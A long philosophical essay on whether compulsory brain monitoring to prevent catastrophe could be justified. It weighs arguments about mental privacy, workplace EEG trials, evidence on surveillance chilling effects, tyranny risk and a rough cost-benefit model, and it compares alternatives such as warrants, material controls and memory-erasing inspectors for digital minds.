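Constitutions are hard to change. An American amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states. In India, the Supreme Court can strike down a constitutional amendment that damages the Constitution's basic structure, which probably includes the right to life and liberty.

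Changing the Covenant would be harder still. The UN General Assembly would have to approve an amendment, and two thirds of the Covenant's member states would have to accept it. The amendment would then bind only the states that had accepted it. A state can't easily leave the treaty instead, because the Covenant has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the Human Rights Committee concluded that international law didn't allow it.

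This is a particular problem for the argument from catastrophe, which works only if every country takes part. If 120 states accepted the amendment, the other 50 or so would still owe their citizens absolute freedom of thought, and a plotter could move to one of them.

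## Weighing the loss of mental privacy

Compulsory monitoring would become lawful if every state changed its constitution and joined a new treaty, but whether it was worth having would still depend largely on what Daniel would lose. Several philosophers think people could manage without mental privacy better than we suppose. Their arguments help in judging the proposal, because most of us find the loss so obviously terrible that we rarely say why.

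### Room to change one's mind

Suppose Daniel's boss humiliates him in a meeting. On the bus home, Daniel imagines pushing him down the stairs. Then he composes a letter of resignation, remembers that the boss's wife is ill, and decides to say nothing. Each mood passes in less than ten minutes, and he would be annoyed if anyone reminded him of the first.

Rainey, Martin and colleagues, in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, raise the concern that people whose minds are open to view lose some freedom to deliberate because they can't think things over in private. People often have to think an ugly or stupid thought before they can reject it. An inspector would read Daniel's tentative thoughts along with his conclusions, so Daniel might try not to have tentative thoughts at all.

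In *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2017) argues that such fears are exaggerated, because other people's gaze would be much less oppressive if everyone's mind were open to everyone else. Shame depends partly on comparison. Daniel is ashamed of the staircase fantasy because he assumes his colleagues don't have such fantasies, but if he could read their minds, he would probably find that many of them do.

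Lippert-Rasmussen also answers the philosopher David Velleman, who traces shame to losing one's standing as someone who decides how to present himself. Even if everyone knew all the facts about Daniel's mind, they would still have to interpret them, and Daniel could argue for his own interpretation. In the same way, two people who know every line of a poem can still persuade each other about what it means.

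This seems right about friends and colleagues, who would hear Daniel out. It is less convincing about a monitoring agency, whose software would interpret the staircase fantasy before he knew anyone had noticed it. The argument about shame also depends on Daniel being able to see into other people's minds, which the proposal doesn't allow.

### Choosing who knows what

Mental privacy also helps people have different kinds of relationships. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that this is why we need control over who knows what about us. Daniel, for example, tells his wife that he is afraid of dying and talks to his colleagues about football. If his colleagues knew about the fear too, telling his wife would no longer be a sign of special trust.

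Lippert-Rasmussen replies that intimacy could depend on what people agree to talk about rather than what they know. In his example, a friend and a taxi driver both know about someone's sexual fantasies, but only the friend may mention them. We already have customs like this. For example, neighbours who hear a quarrel through the wall usually pretend they didn't.

Lippert-Rasmussen admits that children are a harder case. Katharina Hadjimatheou objected that stressed parents sometimes have thoughts that would damage their relationship with a child who learned of them. He sees considerable force in this, and says he could restrict his claim to adults or reply that we romanticise children if we think they couldn't cope. Daniel's daughter might cope with knowing that he once briefly wished she hadn't been born, but it is hard to see why anyone should make her find out.

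Zuk (2024) objects that defining mental privacy as control doesn't work for minors who can't yet govern their own lives, and that the scope and strength of the control are unclear. A four-year-old has little control over who knows what he feels, yet recording his brain all day seems to wrong him too. So control is probably only part of what matters. Tunick (2017), in *Brain Privacy and the Case of Cannibal Cop*, starts from control but connects it with autonomy, reputation and dignity, and at least dignity applies to small children.

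### If everyone could read everyone

Lippert-Rasmussen defends a world in which minds are open to each other, but compulsory monitoring would open Daniel's mind to an agency whose officers kept their minds closed to him. In a note, Lippert-Rasmussen says that if only the state can choose whose private conversations to broadcast, people can object to that imbalance of power even if they don't object to the loss of privacy itself. His argument therefore doesn't answer one of the main objections to the proposal.

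A defender could change the policy so that everyone can read everyone else's mind, including officials'. That would make it harder for officials to abuse the system in secret, but it would expose people to their neighbours. Bostrom worries that ubiquitous surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose itself on all aspects of life, leaving people with unpopular beliefs no refuge in anonymity. A gay teenager in a village where nearly everyone hates gay people would take little comfort in being able to read his neighbours' minds too. The argument that shared exposure reduces shame works for thoughts that most people have, but he needs protection for one that few people around him share.

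Letting everyone read everyone else's mind would also undermine the safety argument. An engineer who discovered how to make a heater explode could now warn only the manufacturer. If her mind were open to everyone, the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization if they could, would learn the method as soon as she did. A society that feared dangerous knowledge would have to keep some minds closed to the public, presumably starting with those of its security officials.

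### Reading brains and reading faces

People read each other's minds all the time without any equipment. *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content*, a paper on the harm of neurotechnological mind reading, distinguishes the telepathy of science fiction from the ordinary kind of mind reading that helps people to understand each other and cooperate. Ryberg (2017), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*, asks how the use of a device could violate a right if the ordinary kind doesn't. If you see a man eat a biscuit and then hear him deny it, you know he is lying, whether or not he wants you to know. Nobody thinks you have violated his rights. Ryberg considers several differences that might matter:

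- **Directness.** A scanner doesn't give direct access to a thought either, because somebody has to infer the thought from the signal.
- **Reliability.** Brain-based lie detectors often make mistakes, whereas the conclusion about the biscuit is nearly certain.
- **Control.** Someone in a scanner can spoil the recording by moving his tongue, but people can't help blushing.
- **Amount.** A device might reveal much more than a face does, but any limit seems arbitrary. It would be odd if two minutes of mind reading were harmless and two and a half violated a right.

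Ryberg claims that it is hard to define a right to mental privacy that forbids involuntary brain reading without also forbidding us to notice that someone is sad. He doesn't conclude that such brain reading is harmless, and says it might violate some other right or have bad consequences.

Ryberg's point about amount is his least convincing. Driving past a school at 100 is clearly wrong even if setting the limit at 30 rather than 31 is arbitrary, and recording someone for every waking hour of his life isn't a borderline case either. Ryberg also tests the differences mostly one at a time, while a compulsory headset combines several. Daniel couldn't take it off, it would keep a record, and the people receiving the record could arrest him. None of this is true when a friend notices that Daniel looks sad, so he could have a right against the state's headset without having one against his friend's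 observation.

Susser and Cabrera (2023) make a different sceptical argument in *Brain Data in Context*. They accept that neurotechnology raises serious privacy concerns but think that, at least for now, these are no different from those raised by gene sequencing or online surveillance. They recommend the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. Under those norms, a neurologist may study Daniel's EEG to treat his epilepsy but may not send it to his employer. Susser and Cabrera fear that campaigners who emphasise what is special about brains may weaken the effort to get better privacy law for everything else.

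Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, gives the example of an employer who receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score might come from a wearable brain sensor or from the applicant's old posts, and the employer can reject her either way. Both sources can be inaccurate. Horiuchi cites a study in which language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the people's own reports, so they accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in those reports.

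The comparison shows that posts and phone data need protection too. It doesn't make the proposal less alarming, because a law forcing everyone to hand over their diaries, messages and search histories would also be alarming. Horiuchi adds that features such as surgery, continuous recording that is difficult to refuse, and a direct link to a device that intervenes can make brain monitoring worse. Brain monitoring would also be harder for Daniel to avoid than monitoring of his Facebook posts, because he can't stop thinking.

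*Neurotechnological applications and the protection of mental privacy* takes a middle position, suggesting that even if neural data is unique, protecting people from its misuse may not require new strategies. This view concerns how to protect mental privacy and gives a government no reason to abolish it.

### Punishing a thought

Many people object to the proposal because they think it would lead to punishment for thoughts. In his essay *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), the legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow tries to explain what would be wrong with that. His argument has two premises:

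1. People have a right of mental integrity, which means that nobody may directly and forcibly manipulate their minds.
2. The state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may also use direct force to stop it. Mendlow calls this the Enforceability Constraint.

For example, a police officer may grab the arm of a man who is about to throw a brick through a window, so the state may punish people for throwing bricks. But if the man is sitting at home wishing he could break the window, the officer may not forcibly remove the wish from his mind, so under the Enforceability Constraint the state may not punish him for it.

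The second premise is the weak point. Brennan-Marquez (2019), in a reply called *The Power to Punish*, agrees that the power to punish and the power to control are connected, but thinks Mendlow has the connection backwards. If so, the ban on mind control can't explain why the state may not punish thoughts. Another possible explanation is that nobody has been harmed yet, and people who form an intention often abandon it.

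Even if Mendlow is right, his argument doesn't rule out monitoring, because a device that only reads Daniel's mind doesn't manipulate it. The argument does count against the God Machine, which manipulates minds, and against jailing Daniel to punish his intention. A government could also say it was detaining him to prevent imminent harm, not because his thought was a crime. The constraint allows that kind of prevention, which is what supporters of the safety argument want.

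The law already comes closer to punishing thoughts than people usually admit. Mendlow's *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate crime laws punish offenders for their malevolent intentions while claiming to punish their conduct. If buying fertiliser is a crime only when the buyer means to build a bomb, the intention is what separates the crime from a lawful purchase. A device that read intentions would tempt legislators to require less and less conduct, until an act as trivial as switching on a heater could complete a crime.

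The case that Tunick examines shows how people may react to what such a device would find. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted online about kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew, including his wife. She found the messages and went to the authorities. In 2013 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge later threw out the verdict because the evidence showed only fantasy, and an appeal court agreed in 2015. By then Valle had spent more than a year and a half in custody.

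Valle had typed out his fantasies at length, and the jury still mistook them for a plan. Jurors would have the same difficulty with fantasies decoded from brain scans, and monitoring would expose far more of them, since most people never type theirs out. Tunick notes that Valle faced moral reproach as well as legal punishment. An acquittal doesn't undo the reproach, and neither would a second check that cleared someone a monitor had flagged.

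### Brain sensors at work and at school

Some people already wear brain sensors because an employer or a school wants them to. The best-known reports come from China, and they mix things that reporters saw with claims by people who had a product or a programme to promote:

| Setting | What outsiders have reported | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories and a power company | Some workers wore caps fitted with sensors | The caps detected rage and anxiety, and raised profits |
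| Drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai railway | A newspaper repeated the maker's account | Drivers used the device regularly, and it was over 90 per cent accurate |
| A primary school in Jinhua, 2019 | Pupils wore headbands, and officials stopped the trial | The headbands measured and improved attention |
| Mining and road haulage in Australia and elsewhere | Companies bought fatigue-sensing headwear | The number of users and the accidents prevented |

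The *South China Morning Post* reported in April 2018 that Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric was using sensors in workers' caps to look for emotional changes, and that managers adjusted the pace of production in response. An official at the power company State Grid Zhejiang told the paper that profits had risen by about two billion yuan since it introduced such a system in 2014. Nobody has published a comparison with similar workers who didn't wear the caps, so it is impossible to know how much of the increase, if any, was due to them. EEG can detect drowsiness fairly well, but it is much more doubtful that a cap could recognise rage on a noisy production line.

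Jin Jia, a Ningbo University researcher who worked on the caps, said that workers resisted at first because they thought the device could read their minds, but later got used to it. Workers may also stop complaining because it is bad for their careers. Jin also said that after a warning, a manager might send the worker home for the day or move him to a less critical post. A worker could therefore lose his position because of the device even if it couldn't read his thoughts.

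In Jinhua, the *Wall Street Journal* filmed pupils wearing headbands made by BrainCo, a Massachusetts company. A light on the front showed the class whether the child was concentrating, and teachers and parents received reports. One boy said his parents punished him for low scores. The local authorities suspended the trial in October 2019 after an outcry on Chinese social media. This gives some reason for hope, because public anger stopped a monitoring scheme within days in a country where protest is risky. But the trial involved only one school, and no senior official had staked his reputation on the headbands.

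Fatigue sensors for drivers are the easiest form of brain monitoring to defend. SmartCap, developed in Australia, fits inside a hat or helmet and warns drivers who are struggling to stay awake. Farahany wrote in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) that more than 5,000 companies used it. That figure seems to come from the industry, and it doesn't show how many drivers could refuse. A sleepy driver of a 200-tonne truck is a danger to others whatever he is thinking about, so the device can warn of that danger without decoding any thoughts.

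Soldiers and suspects have even less freedom to refuse. Scientific American's *Do We Have a Right to Mental Privacy and Cognitive Liberty?* reports that armed forces are testing devices that look for deficiencies in soldiers' brain activity. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) notes that criminal justice systems in Slovenia, Italy, England and Wales, and the Netherlands have used brain-reading technologies, typically to help determine guilt, responsibility or the risk of reoffending.

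These programmes show that institutions will act on brain readings without good public evidence that the readings mean what the seller claims, and that the people wearing the devices seldom have much say. None of the programmes resembles the strong version of the proposal.

### What people do when they feel watched

Bostrom suggests that people who believe everything they say is "on the record" might become more guarded and blandly conventional, but he cites no data. Researchers have tested this idea for ordinary surveillance using Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013, which revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. The surveillance had been going on for years, so any sudden change in behaviour after the leaks probably came from people learning about it.

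Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Visits fell abruptly after the 2013 Snowden leaks, by roughly 20 to 30 per cent depending on the analysis, and the long-term trend also turned downwards. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in several countries and found a drop of only a few per cent in searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

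Neither study can follow individuals. Visits to terrorism articles also depend on the news, and people who stopped visiting Wikipedia may have read about al-Qaeda somewhere else. But the two results agree, and some people apparently stopped reading encyclopaedia articles, which is legal and harmless, because it might look suspicious.

Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring what they did online. The reminder made people less willing to speak up when they thought most others disagreed with them, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. So monitoring may mainly silence the people who trust it. This was a single online experiment that measured what people said they would do, and it needs repeating.

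Evidence on the effects of much harsher surveillance comes from East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, had about 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million by 1989. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared places on either side of district borders where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. It found that heavier spying led to lower incomes and less trust in other people and in institutions, years after the regime had ended. But the Stasi also ruined people's careers and jailed them, so the study can't separate the effects of being watched from the effects of these punishments.

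These findings all concern outward behaviour and apply only partly to thoughts. It is much harder to avoid thinking about something than to avoid clicking on an article. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people trying not to think of a white bear for five minutes still thought of one more than once a minute on average. When they were later free to think about it, they did so more than people who had never tried to suppress the thought.

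The findings apply better to whatever prompts the thoughts. If Daniel knows that a device responds to violent ideas, he can't simply stop having them, but he can give up thrillers, skip the news and avoid friends with strong opinions. The Wikipedia results suggest that a noticeable minority would do something like this. The effect might be larger than it was in 2013, because each person would know that the device was monitoring him specifically, not just internet use in general. But it might fade as people got used to the device, as Jin said the factory workers did.

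There is a little evidence that surveillance affects mental processes people don't control. *Big brother* (Seymour et al., 2024) measured how quickly 54 students became aware of faces hidden in a visual display. Those who knew cameras were filming them noticed the faces almost a second sooner. The students didn't choose to do this, so it can't have been ordinary self-censorship. But the sample was small, and becoming more alert to faces for an hour is much less serious than losing the ability to think freely.

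### A jury of twenty and two larger polls

Hardly anyone has asked the public about compulsory brain monitoring. The nearest recent evidence comes from a citizens' jury organised for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*, published on 22 July 2026 according to Mondaq, describes the jury. Twenty people, chosen to broadly reflect the British population, met online three times in March 2026. They watched videos, questioned specialists and discussed commercial devices that exist or may exist soon.

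Most jurors knew little about neurotechnology at first and were fairly optimistic about it. They liked medical devices, gadgets for sleep and mood, and fatigue sensors for people who drive or operate heavy machinery. They disliked devices that track concentration in offices and schools. They worried that employers would get rid of older workers or people whose brains worked differently, and that staff and pupils couldn't freely refuse. Most opposed a blanket ban but wanted strict rules. When they divided 190 points among six ways of building trust, they gave more to measures for regulators and lawmakers than to measures for companies.

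The jurors' opinions depended largely on who benefited, whether the data could lead to discrimination, and whether the wearer could opt out. Compulsory monitoring would do badly on the last two. A defender could reply that the jurors accepted fatigue sensors because they save lives, and that stopping mass murder saves more. But detecting fatigue doesn't require reading the driver's thoughts, and one juror pointed out that vehicles can already detect sleepy drivers without brain data.

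Nesta warns that the jury's votes don't represent public opinion. The jurors also didn't consider policing, which Nesta mentions as a subject for a bigger public conversation. One juror couldn't see why anybody would want their data, because it contained no "interesting thoughts of any description", but an agency looking for plotters would still have to read that juror's mind to find this out.

In a larger poll on a related subject, the Pew Research Center asked some 10,000 American adults in November 2021 about brain chips that would let people process information faster. Thirteen per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and 78 per cent wouldn't want a chip themselves. Those chips were voluntary and offered the wearer a benefit, so compulsory implants for surveillance would presumably be even less popular.

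Fear could change this. Just after the first Snowden stories in June 2013, a poll by Pew and the *Washington Post* found that 56 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable for the National Security Agency to track millions of people's phone records to investigate terrorism. If a heater had just destroyed a city, a government might find majority support for headsets within a week. That support would show that people were frightened, not that they had thought about living with the headsets for the next fifty years.

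### When a ruler can see the opposition coming

Under almost every tyranny so far, people have been able to keep their opinions to themselves. In a lecture at the University of Oxford, Ienca quoted the historian J. B. Bury, who repeated the common saying that nobody can stop a man from thinking whatever he chooses as long as he conceals it. Bury thought this freedom was worth little, because people want to tell others what they think. He was writing in 1913 and could take it for granted that people could conceal their thoughts. A monitoring agency would take away even this limited freedom.

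Concealment is politically useful because it keeps rulers ignorant. The economist Ronald Wintrobe describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which the more a dictator frightens his subjects, the more they pretend to support him, and the less he knows about how many really do. *Now Out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses the same idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised nearly everybody, including the governments that fell. Many citizens had hidden their opposition until enough others showed theirs.

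A simple model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how a ruler with better information could prevent a mass protest by detaining one person. Suppose 100 people hate the government. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one other person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on. If the first person protests, all 100 end up protesting. Now suppose the ruler knows everyone's threshold and detains only the second person beforehand. The first person still protests, but nobody joins, because the third is waiting to see two protesters.

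Real crowds are less orderly, and the ruler would probably have to detain more than one person. But the example shows why reading minds could be effective against an opposition. The ruler wouldn't need mass arrests, which might provoke the protest he feared. Outsiders who saw empty streets and few political prisoners might even think he was popular.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary surveillance technology already helps rulers in this way. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. A brain monitor might identify people while they were still deciding whether to protest, before any camera could identify them in the street.

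A device could also frighten people without working very well. Lippert-Rasmussen observes that people feel the threat of surveillance if they believe there is always a significant chance that somebody is watching. A ruler could announce that the headsets detect disloyalty, make a few well-publicised arrests and let rumours spread the fear. Stopping mass murder would require extremely accurate readings, for the reasons given in the discussion of missed plotters and false alarms, but a tyrant who doesn't mind jailing innocent people could manage with much less accurate ones. Brain monitoring might therefore become useful for oppression long before it became useful for safety.

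Bostrom warns that surveillance could shield despots from rebellion, and that global governance would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest group captured a world government, it might never let anyone try a potentially better alternative. The second risk applies to brain monitoring because the safety argument depends on every country taking part.

He also mentions that effective surveillance could have good consequences, such as reducing crime, making harsh punishments less necessary and helping people to trust each other. He stresses that his argument supports only the power to reliably suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. But it would be hard to build a brain monitor with only that power, and people wearing the headsets couldn't tell if a later government changed what the software looked for.

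Once a hostile government controlled the system, abolishing it would be harder than abolishing ordinary surveillance. Opponents have to think of abolishing it before they can find each other and agree on a plan. Under the Stasi, they could think about it in complete safety and, with some luck, organize. From December 1989, crowds occupied the Stasi's offices, partly to stop officers from destroying the files. An agency with brain monitors could intervene as soon as someone thought of abolishing it. Its own officers would wear monitors too, so the ruler could find out which of them were having doubts.

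Some designs would be easier to reverse than others. Millions of people could throw away their headsets in an afternoon, but they would need surgeons to remove implants. A law could make the system expire after two years unless parliament voted to renew it. The weak version would leave most thoughts unread as long as officials obeyed the courts. These safeguards are worth having, but they would work less well under a government inclined to abuse the system.

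### How likely the catastrophe would have to be

A person who thinks mental privacy is an absolute right can stop here and reject the proposal. Everyone else has to compare the loss with the protection. One rough way to do this is to say that monitoring is worthwhile only if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *L* + *q* × *T*.

The letters have these meanings:

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that only brain monitoring could prevent.
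- *e* is the share of such catastrophes that the system would actually prevent.
- *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do.
- *L* is the harm to everyone of losing their mental privacy.
- *q* is how much the system would increase the chance of a lasting tyranny.
- *T* is the harm the tyranny would do.

We can put numbers on the harms by making some debatable assumptions. Suppose the catastrophe just meets Bostrom's threshold for devastation by killing 15 per cent of the world's population, or 1.2 billion people, and the tyranny would be equally bad. Suppose also that the average person would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in order to keep their thoughts private for life. For 8 billion people, that makes the loss of privacy as bad as 8 million deaths, or about 0.67 per cent of a catastrophe. Monitoring then pays only if *p* × *e* is greater than *q* plus 0.67 percentage points:

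| Situation | *p* | *e* | Benefit (*p* × *e*) | *q* | Cost (*q* + 0.67) | Worth it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Remote danger, no risk of tyranny | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.67 | No |
| Moderate danger, good device | 3% | 90% | 2.7 | 1% | 1.67 | Yes |
| Moderate danger, poor device | 3% | 30% | 0.9 | 1% | 1.67 | No |
| Moderate danger, good device, weaker institutions | 3% | 90% | 2.7 | 3% | 3.67 | No |
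| Somebody has published the dial sequence | 90% | 90% | 81 | 20% | 20.67 | Yes |

At 3 per cent, the figure from the earlier discussion of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the answer depends on small differences in *q* that nobody knows how to estimate. Even people who agree about everything else will tend to accept or reject monitoring depending on whether they trust their government.

Placing a high value on privacy does not change the result in the last row. Someone who would accept a 1 in 20 risk of death to keep it would put the loss at about 33 percentage points, and adding the 20 points for tyranny gives 53, still below 81. But in the first row, monitoring fails even with no risk of tyranny. If the catastrophe might kill everyone, *H* becomes much larger and a smaller *p* is enough, although a tyranny that never ended would make *T* much larger too.

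The weak version of the proposal reduces *L*, because most people would never have their thoughts read. It also reduces *e*, because it would miss plotters who give no outward sign. It reduces *q* less, because everyone would still have a device.

The calculation also treats the risk of tyranny as if it began only when the system worked properly. With today's decoders, *e* is close to zero for a man like Daniel who plans in silence, so the left side of the inequality is close to zero even in the world with the exploding heaters. But the right side is already well above zero, because the headsets could frighten people now.

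## Comparing other ways to treat both groups alike

Weighing the benefits of monitoring against its drawbacks compares it only with doing nothing. A government has other options, some of which would burden Daniel much less or give Ruth privacy she now lacks. It should consider them before fitting 8 billion people with headsets, even in the world with the exploding heaters.

### One standard for every search

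The simplest change is to require the police to have the same grounds for suspicion and the same kind of warrant before they search either sibling. With a warrant, detectives would search Daniel's flat and phone, or examine the machine Ruth runs on.

In GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson suggests a rule of this kind for search histories and similar data. He points out that the powers that help a detective find an arsonist also help state attorneys general pursue people who seek gender-affirming care for their children. He thinks a heightened warrant requirement could give police access when they really need it and still protect intimate, religious and political matters. Ferguson is discussing Google searches, but a rule like his needn't distinguish between biological and digital minds.

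The same warrant could still expose the siblings very unequally. Detectives who search Daniel's flat for four hours learn what is in his drawers, but if they copy Ruth's memory, they have everything she remembers. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. People often can't share one fact without revealing others, as when someone shows a doorman her driving licence to prove her age and he sees everything else on it.

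A common standard therefore has to limit what a search reveals as well as when it may start. The police could seize Ruth's letters and files, as they would seize Daniel's diary, but not search her simulated neurons, just as they don't search his real ones. Ruth would then have nearly as much privacy as Daniel has now, and he would lose none. A legislature could instead allow searches of both minds when there is very strong evidence, but then it would have to explain to both siblings why it had made an exception to their freedom of thought.

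This policy protects society about as well as ordinary policing does. Police can catch plotters who leave evidence, but not a man who silently plans to turn a dial. The policy also depends on judges who are willing to refuse warrants. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down only about a dozen of more than 33,000 government applications. Officials may have withdrawn or rewritten their weakest requests first, so the figure doesn't prove that the judges were careless. But a judge with a biological brain might find it easier to imagine being Daniel than being Ruth, and might approve warrants against Ruth more readily.

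### Watching actions and materials

A government could also stop reading Ruth's mind and instead watch what both siblings do. If Ruth ordered DNA from a laboratory, the supplier would ask her the same questions it would ask Daniel. Officials could check the instructions she sends to robots and how much computing power she uses, just as they can check whether Daniel has rented a warehouse.

Bostrom recommends several measures like this for biotechnology. Governments could track important materials and equipment, make suppliers identify their customers, and require background checks for staff in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine.

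American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already assess the employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those people too. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the existing controls. Countries don't coordinate, so a plotter can look for a country with laxer rules. The controls also focus on samples of microbes, although information and technology increasingly matter more. He gives no figures for how many attacks such controls prevent, and these would be hard to collect because so few people attempt one.

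The policy treats the siblings almost equally. One difference is that everything Ruth does passes through a computer that can log it, whereas Daniel can whisper to a friend in the park. To make up for this, the law could list the outputs that officials may check, such as DNA orders and commands to machinery, and exclude her conversations.

Watching behaviour could also reveal people's thoughts in another way. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that builds a detailed and accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from publicly observable behaviour. They find it conceivable that such an AI could violate privacy merely by thinking. If an agency ran it on Daniel's shopping and Ruth's messages, both siblings would lose mental privacy without wearing a monitor. The law would have to restrict what officials may infer, which is much harder to check than what they collect.

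Material controls work best when an attack needs something rare. They do nothing about the heater already in Daniel's living room or about what one digital mind does to another inside a private computer.

### An inspector that forgets

Trask and colleagues use a bomb-sniffing dog as an example of structured transparency, because it can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing what else is in it. Bostrom also suggests structured transparency for surveillance. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector would work similarly. It would have full access to Ruth's machine, report only whether criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection.

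In the blog post *Bits Of Secrets*, the economist Robin Hanson works out the details with a smaller secret. Suppose you want a colleague to stay away from a party because her former boyfriend will be there, but you don't want her to know that he is in town. A computer copies both your minds into a sealed box, where your copy explains the reason to hers. The computer then erases the box, and you both learn only her copy's answer, "yes" or "no". Hanson wonders whether people could use such a box to show investigators that they have no stolen goods.

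Even a box like this could leak more of the secret if it reported how confident the copy was, how long the conversation took, or which sources the copies had looked up. Hanson would therefore run every box for a standard time, hide the sources, and output only a single bit. He also worries that one copy might threaten the other into giving the right answer, so he suggests adding an independent judge who could void the result.

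Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed inspectors whose memories are erased for a different purpose, enforcing treaties between states that don't trust each other. Each state would contribute copied minds to a joint team inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. The inspectors would test citizens for treaty violations, and their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The program would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version, so no state would have to fear that the inspectors would use what they had learned to attack it.

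#### Why software is easier to check

Outsiders can read a software inspector's source code before it examines Ruth, and test it on invented minds with known crimes in them. After the inspection, they can confirm that the computer it ran on is back in exactly its original state. Nobody can confirm the same of a human officer who has read Daniel's thoughts, because the officer will remember them.

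A government could instead put a program in Daniel's headset that erases what it reads. People could check that program too, but not what it was reading. It would have to infer his thoughts from a noisy signal, and confirming the erasure wouldn't show whether the inference was right. A decoder also depends on what it has learned about its wearer, so the headset could delete each day's record of Daniel's thoughts but would have to keep what it had learned about him to continue working.

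Ruth would still have to trust several things that reading the code can't establish:

- **The machine.** It has to be running the published program, on hardware that doesn't secretly send data elsewhere.
- **The input.** The inspector has to see the whole of the right computer. Someone who keeps a kidnapped copy of Ruth on one server could show the inspector another.
- **The erasure.** A restored box doesn't prove that nobody copied the data first. Trask and colleagues think the problem of copying can never truly be solved.
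- **The question.** Whoever can redefine "criminal activity" can make the inspector look for something else.
- **The reviewers.** They have to be good enough to notice a carefully hidden flaw.

Changing the question could undo most of the protection. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 33 well-chosen ones can identify one person among 8 billion, so an agency that could ask a new question every day would need about a month. The question should therefore be as hard to change as the code, and Ruth's representatives should have a say in both.

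Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar difficulty with "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements between rivals. They suggest having the less expert side design the bot and the more expert side inspect it, which makes it harder for the experts to hide something. An organisation of digital persons might likewise design Ruth's inspector and let the state examine it. This fails if the organisation isn't skilled enough to build a working inspector.

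Forgetting also makes mistakes harder to correct. If an inspector checked 10 million digital persons every day and wrongly accused 1 in 10,000, it would accuse 1,000 innocent people a day and then destroy the evidence that could clear them. The box could instead keep a sealed copy after each accusation, which a court could open with the defence present. But a false accusation against Ruth could then expose her secrets to the court.

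Another problem is that the inspector may itself be a person, whose memory the state wipes after every shift. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't work without giving it, but that consent isn't always enough, because a designer can build an AI to give it. A simple program with no moral status would be better, if it could understand a mind like Ruth's.

Cryptography might someday remove the need for a trusted inspector. The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes secure multi-party computation, which lets people who distrust each other calculate a result from their private data and learn nothing else. In the original problem, from 1982, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. But *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes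 that this method requires many messages between the parties, and that another method, computing directly on encrypted data, takes a lot of computation even for fairly simple tasks. Searching a whole mind for crimes would presumably take even more.

The inspector would make the siblings only partly equal. Ruth's secrets would be nearly as safe as Daniel's, but officials would still search her and not him, and she would bear the risk of a breach. *The Age of Em*, the website for Hanson's 2016 book about a society of emulated minds, predicts that most of them will fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. A compromised inspector with full access would give a thief an excellent way to steal a mind. Shulman warns that copied officials who never change their views could enforce either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

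### Watching fewer people

Bostrom mentions two milder policies in notes 45 and 46 of his paper. One would bar people under weak suspicion from dangerous materials, and the other would make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear freedom tags. Either policy could apply to both siblings. An agency might list a digital person who wants to run a million copies of herself and a biological technician who handles smallpox, but not Ruth or Daniel.

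A good list would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it has 8 million people on it, one in every thousand, including 60 per cent of the 8,000 plotters in the earlier example. A test with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would find about 4,750 plotters and flag 80,000 innocent people. That is 17 innocent people per plotter, compared with about 10,000 when the same test screens everyone. At Bostrom's price of $140 a year, tags for everyone on the list would cost $1.12 billion a year, compared with $1.12 trillion for the whole population.

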